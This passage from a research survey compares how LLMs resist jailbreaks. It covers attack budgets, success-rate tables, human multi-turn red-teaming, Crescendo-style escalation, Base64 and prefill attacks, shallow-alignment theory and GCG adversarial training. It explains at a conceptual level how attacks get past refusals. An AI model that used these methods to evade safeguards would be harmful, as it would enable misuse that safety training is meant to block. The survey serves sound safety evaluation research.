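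An attacker could instead repeat CodeAttacker many times, since each run takes few resources, but the extra runs might achieve little. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues made ten prompts with each attack for each of 12 harmful questions. CodeAttacker's ten prompts all worked or all failed on 10 of the questions, while ReNeLLM's results were mixed on all 12. In the earlier formula, this means that most of CodeAttacker's pᵢ are close to 0 or 1, so repetition rarely helps, while ReNeLLM's lie in between, so a few more tries should help a lot. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that ReNeLLM succeeded on 98.7% of requests on average across five models when allowed up to 100 calls to the target, and needed only about four calls per request.

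Tries are also rarely as independent as the formula assumes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-copies of one prompt, separately sampled prompts and prompts revised after feedback produce different curves. Ten near-copies may fail together, so they can amount to little more than one try.

### Ways to equalize budgets

He and colleagues gave every attack the same number of target calls, meaning answers from the model under attack. Every black-box attack needs these calls, testers can count them exactly, and companies limit them by restricting usage and suspending accounts. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100.

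That reversal is in the ranking of attacks, but the same study shows that the ranking of models also changes, even when budgets are equal. The next table gives its results for newer models on 100 harmful requests, with at most 20 calls to the target model per request.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| CodeAttack, eight templates | 33% | 11% | 11% |
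| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |

*ASR within 20 target calls, from He and colleagues.*

Gemini is much more robust than Claude against TAP but much less robust against ReNeLLM. Both gaps exceed 30 points, which is too large to be chance with 100 requests. The older models in the study behave similarly. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded more often on GPT-OSS-120B than on GPT-4o (71.0% vs. 54.5%), while TAP succeeded far less often (22.5% vs. 85.0%). Unequal numbers of tries therefore can't explain these reversals. The small attacker model, Qwen2.5 7B, may still have affected the size of the gaps.

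Attacks that make the same number of target calls can still differ in how often they call an attacker model. In the test of newer models and two GPT-OSS models, TAP called its attacker model about 50 times per request on average, ReNeLLM about 19 times and Best-of-N never. This difference would matter to a company paying for the test, though it might not matter to someone with a free attacker model.

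The choice of unit can change which attack appears to need the larger budget. By Beyer and colleagues' count, standard GCG runs the target model forward 256,000 times and backward 500 times, then has one final answer judged. PAIR needs up to 60 answers from the target and 60 from the attacker model, which at 500 tokens each comes to 60,000 forward runs, plus judging. GCG uses more than four times as many forward runs as PAIR, but PAIR needs up to 60 times as many judged answers.

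| Unit | Where it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Black-box attacks on closed or open models | Leaves out helper models and the length of each call |
| Tokens | Attacks that use several models or long prompts | Treats a token from a small model like one from a large model |
| Computing | White-box attacks on open models | Outsiders can't measure it for closed models |
| Dollars | Estimates of what a real attacker would pay | Prices change and differ between models |

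*Common ways to measure an attack budget.*

Calls to the target model are usually the best unit of budget for comparing models. An equal budget in dollars or computing would allow fewer tries against a large or expensive model, which would then look more robust for reasons unrelated to its safety training. Higher prices and computing needs do hinder attackers, so they belong in estimates of practical risk, such as what it costs to break a deployed product. Hughes and colleagues put the price of 100 Best-of-N samples per request on GPT-4o at $9, for a success rate of 50%. Testers can also fix the success rate and report the budget each attack needs to reach it.

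A single ASR is enough when the attacker can send only one fixed prompt once, or when one model has the lower ASR at every budget that matters. Otherwise, a curve of ASR against budget is more useful, especially when two models' curves cross, when their scores are all near 0% or 100%, or when nobody knows how many tries an attacker will make. The curve often needs no extra testing, because a run of 100 independent tries already contains the result for every smaller number if the testers record which try first succeeded on each request. Attacks that plan their search around a set budget are an exception, because the first 20 calls of a 100-call search may not be the best way to use 20 calls.

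## Human testers and conversations over several turns

Even with equal budgets, tests using automated attacks don't show how a model would do against a person, who can read each reply and change approach. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks by professional red-teamers with six automated attacks on four defended versions of the open model Llama 3 8B. The models are now old, but the study is still a useful example of two defenses ranking differently under human and automated attacks.

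### People against four defenses

Two of the defenses, RR and Cygnet, use circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful content. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model to behave safely despite disturbances to its internal state. DERTA trains the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

The testers worked through a chat interface, so they had no access to weights or token probabilities and couldn't write the opening of the model's answer. Each had up to 30 minutes per request and could send any number of messages. If the first tester got only part of an answer, a second started from scratch. A reviewer checked each full success, and a third tester tried again if the reviewer rejected it. A jailbreak then counted only if GPT-4o also classified the answer as harmful. This last check removed 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks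 that the reviewers had approved, so the human success rates are probably slightly too low.

| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, several turns | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0.0%* |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% | 0.0%* |
| AutoDAN | 0.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 0.0%* |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.8% | 0.0% | 34.2% | not reported |
| AutoPrompt | 1.2% | 0.0% | 23.8% | not reported |
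| Zero-shot | 1.7% | 3.8% | 16.2% | not reported |
| At least one of the six | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0.0%* |

*ASR as the share of 240 HarmBench requests, from Li and colleagues. They took the figures marked with an asterisk from the paper that introduced Cygnet, and they list separate results on Cygnet for only three of the six attacks. AutoPrompt is an older gradient search, and zero-shot means an attacker model without feedback.*

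Human testers succeeded far more often than all six automated attacks combined against each of the three defenses that faced both. The three defenses rank in the same order either way, but the gap between RR and LAT was only 1.7 points for the combined automated attacks, compared with 23.7 points for human testers.

Human testers reversed the ranking of RR and Cygnet. None of the automated attacks worked on Cygnet, while each worked at least occasionally on RR. But the testers jailbroke Cygnet on 169 of the 240 requests and RR on only 124.

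The evidence for this reversal is weaker on the automated side. Cygnet was a closed model, and Li and colleagues didn't run any automated attacks on it themselves. They warn that the earlier paper may have used a different system prompt. Cygnet's lead is also small, at 5.4 points under PAIR and less under the other two attacks. The gap with human testers is nearly 19 points, which is too large to come from chance differences between requests, though it could partly come from differences between testers.

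Comments from the testers suggest two explanations. The first is that RR was harder to persuade over several turns. Once it detected something harmful, it produced gibberish, and one gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so the tester had to go back or start again. One tester found that Cygnet could continue the conversation after a refusal. Ending the conversation removes much of a human attacker's advantage, but it does little to hinder an attack that sends each prompt separately. It can also disrupt ordinary use, since testers reported that RR could produce gibberish in response to harmless medical questions.

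The other explanation is practice. The comments compare each defense with earlier ones, which implies that at least some testers worked on RR first, then DERTA, Cygnet and LAT. One tester found a tactic that worked very well on LAT but had not yet thought of it when attacking Cygnet. If the testers improved as they went along, RR would look more robust than it was because they attacked it when they had the least experience.

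Some weaknesses were specific to particular defenses. A tactic that one tester relied on against DERTA and Cygnet hardly worked on LAT. All four defenses were built on the same model, so this difference probably comes from the added training.

### How a conversation gets past a refusal

In a conversation, the model's reply depends on everything that came before it. *MT-JailBench* writes this as

r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1})

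where q_t is the attacker's message at turn t, H_{t−1} is the conversation up to that point, and r_t is the reply of the model M. An attacker can therefore change the reply by changing the history, even if the latest message would have led to a refusal on its own.

Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024, is the standard example of an automated multi-turn attack. It opens with a harmless question on a related subject. Each later message asks for slightly more and builds on what the model has just written. If the model refuses, the attack rewords the message and resends it. The harmful content appears only near the end, when the model itself has written much of the text leading up to it.

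An attack spread over several turns can work because no single message has to look harmful. A safeguard that checks messages one at a time may therefore miss the purpose of the whole conversation, a problem that *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) raises for jailbreak detectors. The model may also have accepted the attacker's framing or supplied part of the answer by the time the request becomes explicit. Li and colleagues add that developers often use short, single-turn examples to train models to refuse, which would leave long conversations poorly covered.

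PAIR also sends the target many messages, but each one starts a new conversation, so the attack uses feedback from earlier attempts without building up context in the target.

### Attempts, skill and turns

The testers in Li and colleagues' study had three advantages over most automated attacks: they were skilled, could make many attempts, and could use several turns. Studies that compare single prompts with conversations often vary more than one of these factors at once.

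*AutoAdv* (2025), which uses an attacker model, reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% for a single turn. The gap could come from the extra tries rather than the conversation, because five independent tries at 35% would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%. Five separate tries would probably achieve less than that because real requests differ in difficulty, but these two rates don't show how much less. A fair test would give the single-turn attack five tries too.

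A high ASR from a "multi-turn" attack may be weak evidence of how well a model resists attack over a long conversation. *PsychJail* (2026) allows up to five turns, but the median success came on the first turn against all four targets, and the average was between 1.20 and 1.37 turns. This isn't typical of conversational attacks, because *PsychJail* trained its attacker model with a larger reward for early success.

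*MT-JailBench* measured the effect of extra attempts more directly by running five multi-turn attacks under two budgets. The larger budget followed each attack's original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. The smaller one allowed 10 exchanges, no restarts and at most three retries per turn. Under the smaller budget, the ASR of X-Teaming, in which several models plan and revise the conversation, fell by 16 to 31 points, depending on the target, and ActorBreaker's fell by 20 to 36. Crescendo's changed by 5 points or less on every target, sometimes rising slightly. Much of the success of X-Teaming and ActorBreaker therefore came from being able to abandon a failing conversation and start another.

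The study also replaced parts of Crescendo with parts of other attacks. Replacing the component that writes the messages reduced success the most. Changing how the attack repairs a refused message, or when it starts over, mattered less. The two strongest attacks base each message on the conversation so far, while the other three plan their messages in advance. This suggests that reacting to the target helps, although the components that write the messages also differed in other ways.

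Evidence conflicts on whether the turns themselves make attacks more effective. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared conversations with single adversarial prompts for the same harmful aims and found that the conversations exposed more weaknesses. It scored one attempt at each, which removes the advantage of repeated attempts. But the single prompts came from a different method and may have been worse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of turns. It also grouped the conversations by how many turns they had needed to succeed, so they had apparently all worked at least once already.

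In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) took the 537 successful human-written jailbreak conversations that Li and colleagues had published, combined the messages of each into one structured prompt, and tested both versions on four other models. The single prompts succeeded 70.6% to 95.9% of the time, up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the conversations.

This is good evidence that a jailbreak developed in conversation can sometimes work as a single prompt. But the comparison favors the single prompts. A person had written each follow-up in response to one model's answers, so it might not fit a new model's answers. The researchers judged only the last reply of each conversation, while the single response could contain answers to every question. One of their scores also used the most harmful result from three ways of combining the messages, which gave the single prompts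 three attempts and the conversation one.

About 92% of the testers' successful HarmBench jailbreaks took more than one turn, and the published conversations average more than five messages each. A longer conversation may therefore help an attacker discover a jailbreak, even when a single prompt can later reproduce it.

Human skill is the hardest of the three to isolate. Li and colleagues didn't test an automated multi-turn attack, because no code for Crescendo was available at the time, and they didn't limit people to a single message. Separating the effect of skill from the effect of multiple turns would take at least four tests, with people and an attacker model each writing both single prompts and conversations under the same limits. None of these studies did that, so the large gap between people and automated attacks in 2024 can't be attributed to human skill alone.

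### Rankings under different conversations

If conversations test a partly separate kind of robustness, model rankings should differ more between single prompts and conversations than between different kinds of conversation. *MT-JailBench* has controlled results that allow a small check of how much rankings differ between kinds of conversation.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
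|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 18.3% | 45.9% | 63.5% | 67.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 11.3% | 34.6% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 25.2% | 39.0% | 59.1% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 7.6% | 22.6% | 28.9% | 17.6% |
| ActorBreaker | 10.7% | 18.9% | 17.6% | 19.5% |

*ASR on 159 HarmBench requests under the tight budget, counting only successes that three judges agreed on, from* MT-JailBench*.*

GPT-5 has the lowest ASR against all five attacks. The four models rank in the same order under the first three attacks. Some of the other three models swap places under the last two, but every swap depends on at least one gap small enough to be due to chance. This is limited evidence that rankings are fairly stable across multi-turn attacks, because it covers only four models and OpenAI's filters may have helped GPT-5.

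Requiring all three judges to agree reversed the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4o with the generous budget. Judged by their own judges, Foot-in-the-Door, which asks for small concessions that gradually grow, had an ASR of 86.8%, and Crescendo had 74.2%. When all three judges had to agree, Foot-in-the-Door fell to 17.6% and Crescendo to 64.8%.

Conley and Chang's finding that 15 closed models ranked differently on single prompts and on conversations is still the best recent evidence for the first half of the prediction. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, the company behind Cygnet, covers more models. It tests how well 54 models resist single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The rates below are for three models that Gray Swan added in November 2026.

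| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

*Chance of a successful jailbreak within one attempt, from Gray Swan.*

The order is the same for both subjects, but these rates combine single prompts and conversations, so they can't show whether the order reverses between the two.

### Tests of current chatbots by people

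Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack anonymous models for prizes. One contest ran from November 16 to 27, 2026. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model. The rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only about a quarter of the participants (1,179) broke any model, and they averaged more than 130 breaks each. People evidently differ greatly in skill and persistence, although some of the successful participants may have reused an attack that worked. If messages were independent, even a 0.3% success rate per message would give a 50% chance of at least one break after about 230 messages.

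The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, tested four consumer chatbots in the spring of 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated October 16 and released on November 18, investigators got information from all four that could help someone plan an attack. They used a scenario about an explosive device with two of the chatbots and one about the electrical grid with the other two. Each test took less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards on all four, such as refusals, deleted content or account suspensions, but got around them with common techniques. GAO then checked the information through research, visits and interviews with experts. According to GAO, the information wasn't new, but the chatbots combined it into plans within hours.

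*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the investigators began with prewritten prompts from standards bodies and academic studies, which failed on all four chatbots. They succeeded after improvising follow-ups based on the replies, which suggests that responding to the model mattered. A test limited to the prewritten prompts would have found all four robust. However, the improvised messages were also additional attempts, so this comparison, too, can't separate the effect of adapting to replies from the effect of trying more times.

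The choice of what to count made an even larger difference. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate below 1%. But the investigators eventually got what they wanted, so ChatGPT failed its only test if the whole test counts as one attempt. That result is the one an attacker cares about, though a developer looking for particular faults may learn more from the count of individual responses.

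Cisco's researchers reached a similar result in far fewer turns. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Success rates reached 88%.

GAO's and Cisco's tests support the claim that leading chatbots could still be jailbroken in 2026, but they don't show whether any one chatbot is more robust than the others against every attack. GAO didn't publish which chatbot was which, and it randomly assigned each chatbot only one of the two scenarios. The companies also say their products have changed since the spring.

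### Limits of human testing

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so samples are often small. GAO ran one test per chatbot. Li and colleagues used 240 requests for each defense but as few as six testers, and the number of testers matters as much as the number of requests.

Suppose testers' success rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average for six testers then has a standard error of 20/√6, or about 8 points, and the difference between two separate groups of six has a standard error of about 12 points. The 19-point gap between RR and Cygnet would be less than two standard errors. Having the same people test both models removes much of the error caused by differences between testers, but Li and colleagues used a changing group.

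When the same people test several models, they learn as they go, so the last model faces more experienced attackers. Researchers can randomize the order of the models for each tester, but they can't do this for models tested in different years. A model tested in 2026 faces people who know the jailbreaks of 2024, so equal break rates in the two years wouldn't mean that the models were equally robust.

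Replaying recorded conversations gives every model the same test, but like other transfer attacks, the recordings can't adapt to a new target.

Effort is also hard to equalize across models. Testers may give up on a model that keeps refusing, or spend most of their time on one that seems likely to comply. Li and colleagues assigned a second tester only after a partial success, so models that gave partial answers could face more attempts than those that gave none. GAO planned to stop each test at the first apparently workable plan, or after 24 working hours without one, which limits comparisons of how severe the failures are.

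Gray Swan hides the models' names, which should stop a model's reputation from influencing how hard people try to break it. Reporting breaks per message adjusts for the number of messages each model receives, but not for who sent them or how good they were. A participant who finds a working attack can repeat it many times on a weak model and raise that model's break rate.

Time is an imperfect measure of difficulty too. Successful attacks on Cygnet took an average of 16.5 minutes, compared with 13.9 for RR, even though people broke Cygnet more often. These averages leave out attempts that failed within the 30-minute limit, so they don't show which defense took more work to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* avoids this problem by including the attacker's effort in its cost estimates. It estimates that breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each.

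Human testers' results also depend on their expertise. Li and colleagues asked testers to recover biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to do this within 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit and let them choose their questions. The testers still outperformed the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 points, but specialists might have done even better. A model that resists skilled jailbreakers who lack subject knowledge may not resist someone who can recognize a useful partial answer and ask the right next question.

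## Theories of why safety training covers some attacks and not others

Models' robustness rankings still change from one attack to another when access and budgets are equal, so researchers have looked for the cause in safety training itself. Some explanations are about the kinds of request the training covered, and another is about the part of the answer it changed. A separate theoretical result is about whether safety training could ever stop every jailbreak.

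### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these objectives can compete. A jailbreak can exploit this by adding a harmless-looking instruction that leaves little room for a refusal. To test this, Wei and colleagues changed the added instruction and kept the rest of the attack the same. Telling GPT-4 to begin with an eager phrase worked on 7 of 32 harmful requests, while telling it to begin with a neutral greeting worked on 2. Banning the usual wording of refusals worked on 8, and reversing those rules worked on none. The difference between 7 and 2 could be due to chance, but the difference between 8 and 0 probably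 isn't.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that a larger model wouldn't remove the conflict between safety and pretraining, because it comes from the training objective. OpenAI's published objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, rewards good answers but penalizes the model for moving too far from its original predictions. Safety therefore competes with pretraining even while the model is learning to refuse.

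Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can understand a kind of input that its safety training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Role-play, first template | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Role-play, second template | 78% | 53% | 0% |
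| Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |

*ASR as the share of 32 harmful requests, from Wei and colleagues.*

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the weakest of the three against role-play and the strongest against Base64. It gave an unclear reply to 91% of the encoded requests, so it probably resisted them only because it couldn't decode them. GPT-4 could decode them, and this ability made it vulnerable to the attack.

Claude's results show how robustness depends on which attacks safety training covers. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and it refused even a harmless request made through role-play templates. But six other attacks, all relying at least partly on unusual input such as encoded text, split-up words or several unrelated requests, each worked on more than 30% of requests. For every request and every model, at least one attack in the study worked.

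The main weakness of this explanation is that developers rarely publish their safety data. Wei and colleagues couldn't check which inputs the training had covered, and without that information almost any successful disguise can be explained afterwards as a gap in coverage.

Many attacks also exploit more than one weakness. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third category, adversarial robustness, for methods such as randomly searching for a suffix, and it lists attacks that combine all three. Wei and colleagues' most successful attacks were also combinations.

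In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) present a newer combination of techniques as support for mismatched generalization. On GPT-OSS-20B, one technique alone had an ASR of 14.3%, and three together had 71.4%. They think the model learned to resist each technique separately but not in combination. The evidence is weak because they tested only one of the three techniques alone, one pair did as well as all three, and the percentages equal one and five of only seven categories of harm. They also suggest that combinations overload the model's safety reasoning, but they didn't measure this.

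*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) offers more direct support. It reports that after safety tuning on three kinds of unfinished prompt, a model became more vulnerable to most of the other kinds.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that ciphers and rarely used languages often got past refusals but produced less useful answers than other attacks with similar refusal rates. A model may therefore rank as less robust to these attacks if the judge counts only refusals than if it also scores usefulness. More capable models may give better answers in these ciphers and languages, which would make the attacks more dangerous.

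### The first-tokens account

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which usually begin a refusal, and leaves the model's later predictions mostly unchanged.

Safety training can make harmful answers rare by changing only how the model starts its answers. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of starting a harmful answer and a 90% chance of continuing once it has started. If training lowers the chance of starting to 0.1% and changes nothing else, the chance of a full harmful answer falls from 45% to 0.09%. But an attacker who gets the model past the opening still has a 90% chance of getting the rest.

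To measure where training had taken effect, Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave each request and the first k − 1 tokens of its answer to a safety-trained model and to the base model from which its developer had made it. They then compared the two models' predictions for token k:

D_k = Σ p_k(v) × log(p_k(v) / q_k(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The safety-trained model gives v the probability p_k(v), and the base model gives it q_k(v). This sum, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. The safety-trained versions had also learned to follow instructions, so the divergence reflects all of their training beyond the base model, not only the safety training.

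Another test showed that changing so little can work because the base models could already finish a refusal, and safety training only had to make them start one. Without safety training, the Llama and Gemma base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, the rates fell to between 1.0% and 16.4%, depending on the wording.

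Supplying the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised the safety-trained Llama's attack success rate from near zero to 42.1%, and supplying 40 tokens raised it to 57.0%. The same weakness could help explain why GCG works, since it is designed to make the model begin by agreeing, and why repeated sampling works, since a model occasionally begins with something other than a refusal.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why ordinary training mainly affects the opening of a response. People rarely write examples in which an assistant starts to comply and then refuses. And if a model always opens with a refusal, training never penalizes it for what it would have written after a harmful opening.

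Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical explanation. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the rest of it confidently, which leaves training little to correct. Suppose that, after some point in the answer, the base model gives every next token in the training example a probability above 1 − ε. Then, when training begins, the gradient of its predictions after that point is smaller than

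C × √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the model's weights affect its raw scores. If ε is close to zero, training barely changes those later predictions.

In Lyu and colleagues' measurements, however, the probabilities levelled off at roughly 0.5 rather than near 1. With ε at 0.5, the limit equals C, which the gradient could never exceed anyway. The proof therefore covers an idealized case, and the measurements support only the looser idea that models become more predictable once they have started an answer.

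The researchers also showed that attacks can work after the opening of a response. When they placed a short harmful passage partway through a refusal, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B went on to produce harmful text more than 75% of the time. The underlying problem may be that models tend to continue whatever they have started, at any point in a response.

Newer models still have this weakness, but in a less simple form. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested supplied openings on 50 open-weight models and found all of them vulnerable. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones. But on six recent models, a generic agreeing opening worked on only 19.6% of requests on average, compared with 47.1% for one that mentioned the request and 73.7% for the most effective type. These models can apparently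 often recover from a generic opening, which should have worked about as well as the others if safety training affected only the first few tokens.

Reasoning before answering may help models resist attacks that supply the start of their output. GPT-OSS-120B complied with 25% of requests when the attacker's text began its reasoning, but with at least 99% when the attack bypassed the reasoning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess each request before replying. The training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision to answer or refuse.

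Training can also affect later parts of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the log-probability of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100. The average reduction was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with a staged method. Assuming natural logarithms, a reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so even the ordinary training affected more than the opening.

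A model may also detect harm but fail to act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harmfulness persisted deep into a harmful answer. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise cautions that the evidence for shallow training comes from selected models and doesn't show that safety is merely a filter added at the end.

### A theorem about the limits of safety training

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions a long enough prompt can always bring out a behavior that training has made rare but not removed. They treat the model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture:

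P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. The proof needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero, however small.
- P₋ behaves badly after every prompt. On a scale from −1 (worst) to +1 (best), its average score is never above some negative number γ.
- The components stay distinguishable. However long the text already is, the next sentence from P₋ favors P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as a difference in log-probability.

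For any small margin δ, there is then a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + δ, with a length in sentences of

L = (1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/δ) + log 4)

The prompt acts as evidence about which component is writing. After a prompt s, the log-odds of the bad component are

log(α / (1 − α)) + log(P₋(s) / P₊(s))

Each sentence typical of P₋ adds about β or more to the second term, so enough of them outweigh any starting value of α. Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 for Llama models and that β is between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) is 20, β is 10 and δ is 0.1, L is about 2.4 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer raises L only to about 3.1.

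Wolf and colleagues assume that a model contains a component that stays bad and distinguishable after every prompt. This is a stronger assumption than the usual summary of their work suggests, which is that any behavior with a nonzero probability can be brought out. Language models give almost every text some probability, but this doesn't prove that they contain such a component. The researchers couldn't extract one from a real model, so they fine-tuned models to imitate it. The prompts they generated this way brought out bad behavior in Llama 2 13B, but the researchers tested traits such as disagreeableness rather than dangerous instructions.

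Many-shot attacks also grow stronger with length, though along a power law instead of the exponential curve that a constant β implies.

The theory fits conversations less well. It implies that an attacker needs more text in a conversation than in a single prompt, because the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊. That makes sense if the model keeps refusing, but an attack like Crescendo avoids this by getting replies that help the attack.

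The theorem gives a reason to expect that no model resists all attacks, if attackers can find and send the necessary prompts. But one model could still rank first against all of them. Suppose the theorem applies to two models with the same P₋ and P₊, but α is smaller in model A than in model B. Any prompt then adds the same amount to both models' log-odds, so A is always less likely than B to behave badly.

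The order can reverse only if the models' components differ, so that one prompt is stronger evidence for P₋ in A and another is stronger evidence for it in B. In the earlier model of robustness, α would contribute to a language model's general robustness, while differences in the components could produce the pair-specific terms. Comparing the models' L values wouldn't settle their order either, because L is an upper limit and shorter prompts may work.

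### Predictions about rankings

The explanations lead to different expectations about when models should change order.

| Explanation | What it predicts about rankings |
|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Models that give refusal more weight do better against all attacks that exploit obedience |
| Mismatched generalization | The order changes with the kind of input, and a less capable model may win against difficult disguises |
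| First tokens | Attacks that force an agreeing opening rank models similarly, but disguises may rank them differently |
| Limit theorem | Nothing |

*Predictions derived from each account.*

Together, these theories suggest that model rankings should be similar for attacks in the same family and differ between families. The HarmBench results broadly fit this prediction, since the rankings under two versions of GCG were much more alike than those under GCG and PAIR. This is modest support, because almost any theory would predict similar rankings for attacks that produce similar prompts.

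Attack families also group attacks by how they modify the prompt, while the theories group them by why the model fails. Two attacks from one family, such as PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, might exploit different weaknesses, which could explain why their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash differed in Security Cube. A stricter test would assign each attack to a weakness before running it, then check whether attacks on the same weakness produce the same ranking of models.

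An experiment by Qi and colleagues partly tested the first-tokens account. After they trained Llama 2 7B to recover from harmful openings, the ASR for five-token openings fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, but GCG's fell only from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same requests. GCG therefore seems to succeed partly, but not entirely, by forcing an agreeing opening.

Mismatched generalization also implies that models with different training data should have different weaknesses. Claude v1.3's resistance to role-play and R2D2's resistance to GCG fit this. But in the small models that Chang and colleagues tested, the pattern of weaknesses depended much more on the individual pretraining run than on its data. The ranking of 91 jailbreak templates by effectiveness also varied mainly by run. After correction for noise, the correlation between models' rankings was 0.980 within a run, 0.741 between runs on the same data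 and 0.713 between runs on different data.

Because the safety training was the same throughout, this shows that coverage isn't the whole explanation, but it can't show how much the choice of safety data matters.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect in larger models. After the same additional safety training, attacks that supplied the opening of the answer had an ASR of at most 5.5% on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, but still 83.5% to 87.5% on Llama 3 8B. Conversely, in the human test by Li and colleagues, four defenses built on one model had different weaknesses. The attacks a model resists therefore seem to depend on both its safety training and the underlying model.

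## Experiments that train against one attack and test on others

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of safety training, because the models differ in so many other ways. Experiments that train one model against one kind of attack and test it against others come closer. If the model also resists the other attacks, the training may have generalized. But the training may instead have taught a poorly protected model to refuse plain harmful requests, or made it refuse more of everything, including harmless requests.

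### R2D2 and the attacks it never saw

R2D2 is the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. GCG takes about 20 minutes to build a single prompt against a model of this size, which is too slow to repeat from scratch at every training step. The researchers therefore kept a pool of 180 GCG prompts and went on improving them as the model changed. Each of the 500 training steps had three parts:

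1. They drew eight prompts at random from the pool.
2. They ran five steps of GCG on each prompt against the current version of the model.
3. They adjusted the model's weights to reduce the sum of three losses.

Two of the losses deal with the attack:

L_away = −log(1 − P(t | x))

L_toward = −log P(r | x)

Here x is the GCG prompt, t is the harmful reply that GCG optimizes for, r is a fixed refusal, and P is the probability the model gives to each reply. The away loss is 2.3 when the model gives t a probability of 90%, and 0.1 when the probability is 10%. The third loss is computed on ordinary conversations and keeps the model useful. Every 50 steps, the researchers reset a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

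The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which also started from Mistral 7B and learned from similar conversations but had little safety training.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| Attacker model without feedback | 79.3% | 1.6% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| AutoDAN | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| PAP | 31.1% | 20.7% |
| PAIR | 70.0% | 57.5% |
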